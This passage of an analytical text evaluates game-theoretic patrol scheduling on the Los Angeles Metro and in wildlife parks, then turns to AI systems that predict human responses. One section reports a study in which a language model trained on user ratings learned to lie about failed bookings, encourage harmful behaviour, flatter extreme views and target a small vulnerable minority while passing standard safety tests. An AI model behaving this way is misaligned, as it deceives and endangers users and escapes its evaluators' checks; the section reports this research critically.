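Fare evasion and poaching are common enough for researchers to compare patrols by counting offences, whereas attacks on airports and harbours are too rare. Researchers have run such tests on trains in Los Angeles and in wildlife parks in Uganda and Cambodia. But officers can count only the offences they discover, so a patrol that records more offences may not be preventing more of them.

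### Ticket checks on the Los Angeles Metro

In 2012 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department began testing TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), a program that scheduled ticket checks on the city's Metro trains. The stations had no gates or turnstiles, so riders could board without paying and risk a fine. Consultants had estimated that fare evasion cost the system $5.6 million a year.

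The sheriff's department is the leader in this game, and the riders are the followers. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues assume that riders take the same trip every day, know exactly how likely an inspection is, and choose whatever costs them less on average. A ticket costs $1.50 and the model's fine is $100, so riders pay if the chance of an inspection is above 1.5% and evade the fare if it is below.

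The department's payoff is its total revenue from tickets and fines. The game is zero-sum because the department receives whatever the riders pay. The best commitment is therefore also the maximin policy, and riders' mistakes can only help the department.

The software treats each station at each time as a point in a network. The links between points are the moves officers can make: riding to the next station, or staying to check people leaving the platform. The software calculates how often officers should use each link, then draws complete patrols that match those frequencies. In the patrols with the highest revenue, officers switched between trains and platforms about 19 to 27 times in four hours. Adding a penalty for each switch brought the average below ten and reduced revenue by no more than 3%.

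In simulations of one team patrolling the Red Line for seven hours, only 7% of riders had a clear reason to evade, with an expected fine below $1.30. But nearly half faced an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70. As in the two-target game, optimizing had left many followers almost indifferent, in this case between buying a ticket and evading. This does little harm to revenue, since these riders pay about the same on average either way, but it could greatly affect how many people travel without a ticket.

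### Recovering from interruptions

Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, report that officers had to break off the first schedules in four of five trial patrols. An officer who stopped to write a citation would miss the next train, and the remaining instructions no longer made sense. Officers often gave up on the schedule at that point.

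The researchers rebuilt the scheduler as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several situations with known probabilities. Each situation is a station and a time. The new policy specifies what to do in every situation an officer might reach, including after a delay. Officers see an ordinary list of trains and stations on a phone. If they are delayed, they request an update, and the phone finds the closest matching station and time and shows a new list from there.

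The researchers did not know how often the leader's own staff would be delayed or for how long. They generated many versions of the problem with random delays of up to 30 minutes, computed the best policy for each version, and tested it on all the others. They then used robust optimization, choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

In simulations of the Red Line with a 5% chance of a ten-minute delay, the evasion rate rose from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the schedule after an interruption, but barely changed if they could update it. Abandoning the schedule reduced revenue by only about a quarter. The difference is probably due to near-ties between buying a ticket and evading, since a small drop in inspections is then enough to make many riders stop buying tickets. Real riders would not notice the drop so quickly.

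The new scheduler became part of MOPSS (Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System), which Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) describe in *Security Games in the Field*. MOPSS has separate games for fare evasion, terrorism and ordinary crime, because the three kinds of offender behave too differently to fit one model.

### Twenty-one days on the Blue Line

In July and August 2013, pairs of officers tested the fare schedules on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. They patrolled for up to two hours on each of 21 weekdays. On 11 days they followed game-based schedules, and on the other 10 they followed schedules built by picking each action at random with equal probability. The officers did not know which kind they were following.

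Officers could also ask for a new schedule from a better location if they thought the current one was a waste of time. They did this on 8 of the 10 days with random schedules and never with the game-based ones, so the results for the random schedules benefited somewhat from the officers' own knowledge.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-based schedules | Random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
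| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The game-based schedules produced about 63% more captures, which include warnings, citations and arrests. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated each half-hour as independent because the officers checked different people each time. Half-hours on the same day share officers and conditions, so the 21 days provide less evidence than about 54 independent half-hours would.

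The last row, calculated from the published averages, shows that officers caught almost the same share of the passengers they checked under both kinds of schedule. The gain came from checking 59% more passengers under the game-based schedules. The software used ridership figures to send officers where there were more people, but it did not find places where people were more likely to evade.

Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the busiest stations might have worked as well or better over three weeks. They expect riders to learn such a fixed pattern eventually, but the trial was too short to test this. It was also too short for riders to learn the inspection probabilities, so they describe it as a test of a maximin policy. The trial is good evidence that the software can plan productive patrols around train times and interruptions, but it provides almost no evidence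 about the prediction that riders respond to the policy.

According to Yin and colleagues, people at the sheriff's department had been writing the schedules, although *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes the random schedules as the status quo. The trial compared the software with random schedules, so it does not show whether the software would have done better than the department's staff.

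### Captures and deterrence

Ticket checks are meant to make people pay, and a patrol that achieves this has fewer people to catch, so an evaluator who counts captures can prefer the worse policy. Suppose 1,000 riders follow the rule in TRUSTS exactly. If the chance of an inspection is 1%, they all evade, and officers catch about ten of them and collect $1,000. If the chance rises to 2%, they all buy tickets, and the department collects $1,500 and catches nobody.

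A fall in captures is also hard to interpret, because riders may have started paying or may have learned where the officers are. Telling these apart requires measuring the share of all riders who have no ticket, including those the patrols would have missed.

The Blue Line trial could not do this, because both kinds of schedule ran on the same line in the same few weeks. Riders who became more cautious after seeing an officer would have been just as cautious on days with the other schedule. A natural experiment, in which enforcement changes for reasons outside the researchers' control, can avoid this problem if each level of enforcement lasts long enough for riders to notice. Delle Fave and colleagues cite one on ticket checks in Edmonton, Alberta, which Clarke, Contre and Petrossian published in 2010. When the outcome of such a study is the evasion rate, riders who start paying count as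 a success.

Delle Fave and colleagues proposed a trial lasting about a year to measure how riders react to game-based schedules. They note that police forces usually avoid long experiments because these interfere with everyday security.

### A terrorism exercise and a crime patrol

In a one-day exercise to test the terrorism schedules in MOPSS, 80 officers in 23 teams protected ten stations. They patrolled for three hours on schedules written by people, stopped for an hour to discuss how it went, and then patrolled for three more hours on the software's schedules. Observers at each station filled in a questionnaire every half-hour, rating their agreement with 12 statements about security.

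The software's schedules scored higher on every statement except one, about whether the schedule had kept officers from completing an action. But the officers always used the software's schedules second, after practising for three hours and discussing their work, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of better schedules from that of practice or the time of day. The observers were also rating how secure the stations seemed, and nobody was trying to attack the stations.

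The test of the crime schedules was even smaller. Two pairs of officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours on each of two days, wrote five citations and made two arrests. Delle Fave and colleagues say this validates their model of criminals who act when they see an opportunity. The trial had no comparison, so it shows only that officers could follow the schedules and that they met some offenders.

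### From a model of poachers to patrol records

The first version of PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), which plans patrols in wildlife parks, used SUQR to predict where poachers would set snares. Perrault and colleagues say this approach was only partly successful with real data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers had found poaching in very few places, and the model did not account for snares they had missed.

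Later versions replaced the theory of how poachers choose with machine learning on patrol records. The software divides a park into one-kilometre squares, called cells, and the year into periods of two or three months. It uses records of whether rangers found signs of poaching in each cell and period, and looks for patterns that link these finds to features such as rivers, roads, villages, animal density and the amount of patrolling in the previous period.

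A machine learning model requires fewer assumptions about poachers than SUQR, which specifies how attacks change when coverage changes. But the defender has less reason to trust the model's predictions about new patrols, because they depend only on whatever pattern the records contain between past patrols and later finds.

Over six years, rangers found poaching in only 14.3% of their records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, 4.7% from Queen Elizabeth and 0.36% from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Older records are also less useful because prices for illegal wildlife products, the number of rangers and the landscape change over time.

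### Snares that nobody finds

A record of poaching requires both a snare and a ranger who notices it:

Chance of a find = chance of a snare × chance that rangers detect it

Suppose two cells each have a 40% chance of containing snares. If snares are present, rangers have a 50% chance of finding them in the first cell, which they search thoroughly, and a 10% chance in the second, which they rarely visit. They will then find snares 20% of the time in the first cell and 4% of the time in the second. A model trained on these finds would rate the first cell as five times riskier. If managers then sent more patrols there, the next set of records would seem to confirm the rating.

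*Comparing law enforcement monitoring data and research data* (Harmsen, Mbau and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that searchers find only 3% to 4% of snares in savannah and about 20% in forest. For their own study, the researchers removed 325 snares while searching along 82 kilometres of routes in a Kenyan conservancy, and interviewed 31 rangers. A third of the rangers admitted not reporting poachers they had seen. The study also found that patrols were predictable enough for poachers to avoid them, the weakness that randomized patrols are meant to remove.

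To measure detection directly, van Doormaal, Lemieux and colleagues placed harmless imitation snares at random points in a South African reserve (*Detecting wildlife poaching*). Rangers on ordinary patrols detected few of them, although they earned a small reward for every snare they reported. Systematic searches, such as walking in parallel lines, found a larger share. But the volunteers and researchers who did these searches, unlike the rangers, knew about the experiment, so some of the difference may come from knowing what to look for.

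Researchers have tried several ways to correct the records for snares that rangers missed. CAPTURE, a 2016 model, separately estimated where poachers strike and whether rangers notice. The following year, a set of decision trees that ignored missed snares ran faster than CAPTURE and predicted the records better. This result doesn't show that missed snares are unimportant, because researchers score these models against what rangers found. Correctly predicting a snare that nobody found therefore does not improve a model's score.

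A later method treats finds as certain and "nothing found" records as uncertain. It trains many models on every find, but each model discards the "nothing found" records from patrols shorter than a different cutoff distance. Models with strict cutoffs therefore use only absences that followed a long search. The software then combines the models' predictions. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, found that this raised a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 0.1 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method makes the absences more reliable, but it cannot recover poaching where rangers have never been.

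### Testing the risk predictions

Most field tests of PAWS examined whether it ranks places correctly by risk. That is easily confused with two other claims, that PAWS helps rangers find more snares and that it reduces poaching.

In the earliest test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth park spent a month patrolling two areas of nine square kilometres each, where the model had predicted poaching but rangers had seldom visited. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, an active wire snare and a cache of ten antelope snares. In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues count three finds in the category that includes most snares, compared with a historical average of 0.73 a month in and around these areas.

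There was no control group, and Xu and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The historical comparison is also unfair, because rangers had rarely patrolled these areas before. Rangers who search a neglected area for a month will probably find more than rangers who hardly went there, even if the area was chosen at random.

The next test in the same park was much better. Over eight months, rangers patrolled 27 areas without knowing the predictions. Five were high-risk areas, where the model had predicted snares in at least five of the nine cells, and the other 22 were low-risk. Rangers found snares 15 times in 130 kilometres of walking in the high-risk areas and 4 times in 322 kilometres in the low-risk ones, so the rate per kilometre was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas.

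However, rangers found snares in only two of the five high-risk areas. The published average and standard deviation imply that one area had 12 of the 15 finds. The model put that area in the right group, but the ninefold difference is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends so heavily on one area.

Xu and colleagues then ran tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok with three levels of risk. They again chose places with little past patrolling and did not tell rangers the predictions. The table shows the results of the controlled tests, converted to finds per 100 kilometres of patrol. In Queen Elizabeth, a find is a snare sighting. In the other parks, it is a cell where rangers found signs of poaching.

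| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, eight months | 11.5 | not used | 1.2 |
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the first Murchison Falls test, rangers found less poaching per kilometre in the high-risk areas than elsewhere. Xu and colleagues instead report the share of patrolled cells with poaching, which rose with predicted risk in both tests. From the highest-risk group to the lowest, the shares were 33%, 24% and 20% in the first test and 47%, 21% and 8% in the second.

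Uneven search effort skews both measures. Over the two tests, rangers walked about five kilometres in each high-risk cell they visited and a little over two in each of the others. The extra searching makes them more likely to find poaching in a high-risk cell, which inflates the share of those cells where poaching was found. But a cell counts only once however many snares it holds, so the extra kilometres add little to the count and lower the rate per kilometre. The Murchison Falls results probably reflect a real difference in risk, but its size is unclear.

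The evidence from Srepok is stronger because rangers covered a similar distance in each cell they patrolled, between about 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres. They found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk cells, 5 of 40 medium-risk cells and none of 36 low-risk cells. In a second test, in February and March 2019, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and no low-risk cells. Both results were statistically significant.

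The tests are good evidence that PAWS can rank neglected parts of a park by the chance that rangers will find poaching. They are weaker evidence about poaching itself, since snares may be easier to find in some kinds of terrain. The tests also did not examine how poachers respond once rangers act on the ranking, so they don't show whether PAWS has the same gap between accurate predictions and good patrols that Ford and colleagues found on road networks.

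### Do rangers find more snares?

None of these trials compared patrols that use PAWS's recommendations with patrols that rangers plan themselves, which would be necessary to test whether PAWS increases finds. In Murchison Falls, rangers spent more time in the high-risk areas without knowing which areas the model had rated high-risk, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's predictions match the rangers' expertise. If so, the model may add less to what rangers already know than the difference between high-risk and low-risk areas suggests.

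A different project provides better evidence for the general approach. Gholami and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Critchlow and colleagues (2016), which covered nine patrol posts and did not use PAWS. Directing patrols to selected areas significantly increased the detection of illegal activity.

During the first month of the Srepok test, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. But the number of rangers had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, and there was no similar area without the software for comparison. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, at most 19 of them in the test areas, so much of the success came from elsewhere in the park.

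Xu and colleagues also report that planning patrols with uncertainty in mind increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. This figure does not come from the field. They computed it from historical data by giving each cell a score:

Score = predicted chance of a find × (1 − β × uncertainty)

Uncertainty and β both range from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the plan is. The evaluation used this score to compare a plan that maximizes it with a plan that ignores uncertainty. The cautious plan cannot score lower, apart from small approximation errors.

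Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance of a find in one cell with uncertainty of 0.8, and a 25% chance in another with uncertainty of 0.1. With β at 1, the scores are 0.06 and 0.225. Moving a ranger from the first cell to the second raises the score by 275% but lowers the predicted chance of a find. The 30% gain is therefore an improvement in a score that penalizes uncertainty, and only a field test could show whether rangers would find more snares.

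The cautious plan also preserves gaps in the records, because it sends fewer patrols to the places where the model is most uncertain, which are those that rangers have rarely patrolled. Xu and colleagues suggest that managers could also use the uncertainty map to choose places to explore. That would fit Sinha and colleagues' advice to collect data under varied policies, though some patrols would find nothing.

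The figure of 800 parks often mentioned in reports on PAWS is the number of protected areas that use SMART, a program for recording patrols, not the number that plan patrols with PAWS. In 2020, Perrault and colleagues wrote that engineers were still adding PAWS to SMART.

### Does poaching fall?

None of the park trials measured whether poaching declined. The patrol planner is designed to maximize the expected number of cells where rangers detect poaching, not to reduce poaching. A patrol that scared every poacher away would score zero, and so would a fare patrol that deterred every evader, if it were scored by evaders caught. Removing snares saves animals, so the objective is reasonable if patrols have little effect on what poachers do. But the original security games assumed that followers observe the patrols and respond, and this objective gives no credit for deterring them.

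Poachers can also respond by moving. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that more patrolling reduces poaching in a cell but pushes some of it into neighbouring cells. Suppose poachers set ten snares a month in a cell and move all ten next door when rangers start visiting. If rangers don't patrol the neighbouring cell, their records will wrongly suggest that poaching has stopped. Poachers can also switch to hunting at night, when fewer rangers are on patrol, or hide their snares better.

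The planner that Xu and colleagues used models a separate poacher in each cell, who either sets snares there or does not. More patrolling can change that poacher's decision but cannot send the poacher to another cell, so the planner cannot predict such moves. SUQR can, because its attack probabilities must add up to one and extra coverage at one target therefore always shifts attacks to the others. For the same reason, it cannot represent a poacher who gives up.

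Kong and colleagues address part of the problem with a model that passes information between neighbouring cells and estimates hidden poaching separately from detection. It improved average accuracy on past records by 7% in Murchison Falls and 10% in Queen Elizabeth over the best alternative for each park. In Queen Elizabeth, that alternative was logistic regression, a simple statistical method that beat several more elaborate ones, probably because there was so little data. The new model has not yet been used to direct patrols, but Kong and colleagues propose field pilots among their next steps.

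A trial of whether patrols reduce poaching would need a measure that does not depend on the patrols, such as independent searches of randomly chosen cells inside and outside the patrolled areas. Harmsen and colleagues warn that detecting even a large change this way takes a prohibitive amount of searching. They add that researchers studying city policing needed decades to separate deterrence from displacement, even with more money and better control over conditions.

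## AI systems that act on predictions of human responses

An AI system that chooses an action by predicting how a person will respond faces much the same problem as a defender planning patrols. The system moves first, the person reacts, and a policy that is optimal under the prediction can perform poorly if the prediction is wrong. The main difference is that most people who use an AI system want it to succeed, so their mistakes usually hurt both sides.

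### Cooking with an imperfect partner

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this difference with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Both score 20 points for each soup they deliver.

Developers often train game-playing agents against copies of themselves, and the resulting agents do very well against human experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works because such games are competitive. In their competitive example, an agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. This matches the result for zero-sum security games, where a follower's errors can only help the leader. In their cooperative example, the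 agent picks the option that would earn both players 8 points if the partner replied perfectly, but they get 1 if the partner makes a mistake. This agent is more like the defender who covers A with probability 0.6 and needs the attacker to choose B every time.

Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another trained with a simple model of human play, which learned by imitating about eight recorded games per kitchen. The researchers then paired the agents with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulations with a second model of human play.

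The agents trained without human data had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. Carroll and colleagues think the gap was smaller with real people because people learned these habits and worked around them, which the simulated partner could not do.

A human model did not always help. A planning algorithm did well when the researchers gave it the exact model of its simulated partner. When they gave it the imitation model instead, it got stuck in loops because that model differed slightly from the partner. The agent trained with the imitation model also did worse in the two kitchens where that model was poor. As with patrols, prediction errors do more harm when a policy depends more closely on the prediction.

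Training with the imitation model may also have helped because the model was erratic and exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since agents trained with a varied population still did badly, but they could not rule out that enough variety would work. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) offers some support for variety. It trained an agent to work with partners who follow many different conventions, then tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, only the agent trained on diverse conventions scored above the average for play with an expert human partner. This approach applies robust optimization to cooperation, but one small test does not show that it works better than training with a good human model.

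Training partners also have to vary in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners who all wanted the highest score kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. The laboratory tests of patrols could not reveal this kind of error because the researchers set the players' payoffs themselves, whereas an assistant usually has to guess what a person wants.

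### Language models as predictors of people

The imitation model in the cooking game was useful only for that game, whereas large language models can make predictions about almost any situation that can be described in words. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. This is good evidence that a language model can predict which messages will have larger effects, but weaker evidence that it can predict the size of those effects, because the correlation would be the same if every prediction were doubled.

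Other researchers train language models directly on people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Converting the paper's scores to probabilities shows that, for people outside the training data, Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

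Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the experiments. None of the training games of one kind had three options, but in a version that did, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 66% to the choices people made, compared with 38% for the specialised model. On logic problems, which were not in the training data, the figures were 19% for Centaur and 15% for Llama.

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from their earlier ones. A leader considering a new policy has no earlier choices to supply, because nobody has faced the policy yet. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right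 in most rounds, but it will never switch if it has to play without a person's choices to copy.

Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted the next choice in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone its switch was weaker, and in some runs it stayed with the first option to the end. The choices to be predicted came from a standard learning model, not from people. Namazova and colleagues also used human data from a task that tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted these choices well but did not show the human pattern when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and found that Centaur scored about as much as people did, 54.1 points compared with 52.8. A simulated player can therefore match the average human score without behaving like a person. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM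 agents* (2026) reports a similar result for groups, where language models reproduced the overall course of cooperation but not individual behaviour.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, measured how much accuracy such models lose on unfamiliar experiments. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. The table gives prediction error, so lower is better. The range covers the eight models they considered most comparable.

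| | Experiments in the training data | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the eight comparable models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Error of the best model without this training | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Trained models that beat it, out of 14 | 14 | 3 |

A small model did almost as well as a large one on familiar experiments, but on new experiments most of the trained models did worse than a good language model that had never seen the behavioural data. Oh and Gobet found that their models did use the details of the task, since hiding what people saw and what happened after each choice removed about three-quarters of the benefit of training. Critics had suggested that Centaur mostly continues patterns in past choices without using those details.

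Larger models seem to transfer better. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur did improve on Llama across new tasks. Centaur has five times as many parameters as the largest of Oh and Gobet's models. More varied data may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for unseen studies were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers.

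In a 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues tested language models on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. Their main finding was that models almost always predicted people less well after post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The differences were small, but in the Qwen family they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The assistants that most people use are therefore not the best available models for predicting human responses.

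Assistants often err by being too rational. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason step by step choose the option with the highest expected gain unless they receive other instructions. A system that used such a model to predict its users would assume that they do the same, and that assumption failed when volunteers played against optimal patrols. But models are not always more rational than people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) examined how strongly forecasters react to new data, on a scale where the ideal is 0 in a stable setting and 0.94 in an unstable one. People scored 0.59 and 0.89. GPT-4 scored 0.16 and 0.33, so it was closer to the ideal than people in the stable setting and much further from it in the unstable one. A designer therefore can't correct a model's predictions by assuming that people are always a bit less rational than the model.

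Small changes in wording can also make the predictions less accurate. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' moral judgments did not reliably continue to match people's when the scenarios were reworded. This is a serious problem for a system that searches for the message with the best predicted response, because the one it picks from hundreds of candidate wordings is likely to be one whose effect the model overestimates.

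Predicting a particular person is harder still. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, nationality, education and similar details, but this made almost no difference to accuracy. A person's past behavior is more useful. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) used people's choices in one task to better predict their choices in another, even when the tasks were of different types. An AI company that stores users' past conversations has much more of this kind of data than any psychologist.

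### Manipulation learned from ratings

Of the systems described so far, researchers designed only the deceptive warnings in the Insider Attack Game to exploit people's weaknesses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the Llama model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

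The conversations covered four situations. In the first, the user asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In the second, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to play down the risks. In the fourth, users shared their political views, and the model learned to agree with them, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

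Because it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards harmful encouragement, Williams and colleagues ran versions of the conversations about personal problems in which only some users did. Even when the share was as low as 2%, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice.

Under these ratings, the best policy was to treat the two kinds of user differently. Suppose that out of 100 users, two give a thumbs up only to encouragement and 98 only to sensible advice. Encouraging everyone earns two thumbs up, and giving everyone sensible advice earns 98. A model that can tell the groups apart and give each the response it prefers earns all 100. The background descriptions helped the model tell them apart, since they implied that one kind of user was gullible and dependent and the other was independent. But Williams and colleagues report that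 the result did not depend on telling the model that users were gullible.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data no longer lied, but it steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

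The evidence that such training would have the same effect with real people is indirect. A post-trained model played most of the simulated users, and Binz and colleagues later found this kind of model to be less human-like. Williams and colleagues also call the setup for advice about harmful actions unrealistic, but they argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to give ratings like these. That is reasonable, but the model must also be able to recognize those users, and real people may give less obvious clues than invented biographies do. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to one small model.

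Studies with people have found milder effects. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The update also flattered users in general rather than targeting a vulnerable minority.

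### When a prediction changes behaviour

Training on users' ratings creates a loop, because each new version of the model changes the conversations that users rate. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

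Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the most accurate one for the data that appear once it is in use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, but the same mathematics can describe a video service.

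Suppose that half the users are fans of a genre and half are not. If the service promoted a new series equally to everyone, 70% of fans and 30% of the others would watch it. But the service promotes the series more to people it expects to watch it. Each ten points by which its prediction for fans exceeds 50% raises the share of fans who watch by 2.5 percentage points, and each ten points by which its prediction for the others falls below 50% lowers their share by the same amount.

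The service first predicts a 70% chance that a fan will watch, and 75% of fans do. It retrains and predicts 75%, and 76.25% watch. With further retraining, the prediction settles at about 76.7%, where it exactly matches the share who watch. The last column gives the average squared error for individual users.

| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who watch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
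| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overestimates viewing, predicting 90% when 80% will watch. It still has the lowest error because its stronger promotion makes people more alike and so easier to predict. It is best only by the service's own measure of accuracy, which does not include whether people enjoy what they watch.

Security games have the same distinction between stable and optimal policies. A stable patrol policy is the best one given the attacks that occur under it, as a Nash equilibrium requires. To find an optimal policy, the defender also considers how attacks will change in response, as a Stackelberg leader does. In the two-target game, the stable policy gives the defender a payoff of −1.36, and the optimal policy gives −0.8. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also explains the connection with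 Stackelberg games.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if people's behaviour changes little enough when the model changes and the measure of error meets some conditions. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to the optimal one. But behaviour can jump, for instance when a lender approves everyone above a cut-off score, and retraining may then never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the optimal model is 1/2 and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. With two targets, a defender who always guards the one attacked last month would also keep switching, because the attacker would move to the other target each time.

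A more recent result makes instability look less likely. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome depends at least slightly on something the model cannot influence, such as product quality. He proves that a suitably constrained form of retraining then converges on the direction of that signal, even if the model's own influence is far stronger. This helps explain why systems that retrain on their own effects usually remain stable, but it does not show that the policy they settle on is the best available or good for users.

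Retraining is appealing partly because it requires no theory of how people respond. Finding the optimal model is harder, and some methods in the 2026 survey require a mathematical model of how behaviour changes with the predictions. A company that wants to do better than a stable policy may therefore need the kind of model of human behaviour that often fails in new situations.

### Software as a commitment

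Using a fixed algorithm can commit its owner to a policy more firmly than announcing the policy. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player, called the optimizer, can gain from an opponent who adapts by a known learning rule. The rule is "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds it does about as well as the best single action would have done.

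Under mild conditions, the optimizer can always get close to the Stackelberg payoff on average. Without announcing its best commitment, it plays it with the usual slight tilt and waits for the learner to find the best response. If the learner has only two actions, or if the game is zero-sum, the optimizer cannot do better.

It sometimes can with three actions. The next table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues. The optimizer picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

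| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best commitment gives the optimizer 0. But the optimizer can average almost 1 a round over the whole game if the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 5, while Middle's total falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. After about five rounds, Left's total drops below zero and the learner moves to Right, which gives the optimizer 2 a round. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total stays negative until the end because of the first 500 rounds.

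The learner has no regret by its own standard, because no single action would have earned more than about zero over all 1,000 rounds. A stricter standard applies this test separately to the rounds in which the learner chose each action. The learner fails it, because Middle would have earned more in the rounds when it chose Right. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg payoff against a learner that meets the stricter standard.

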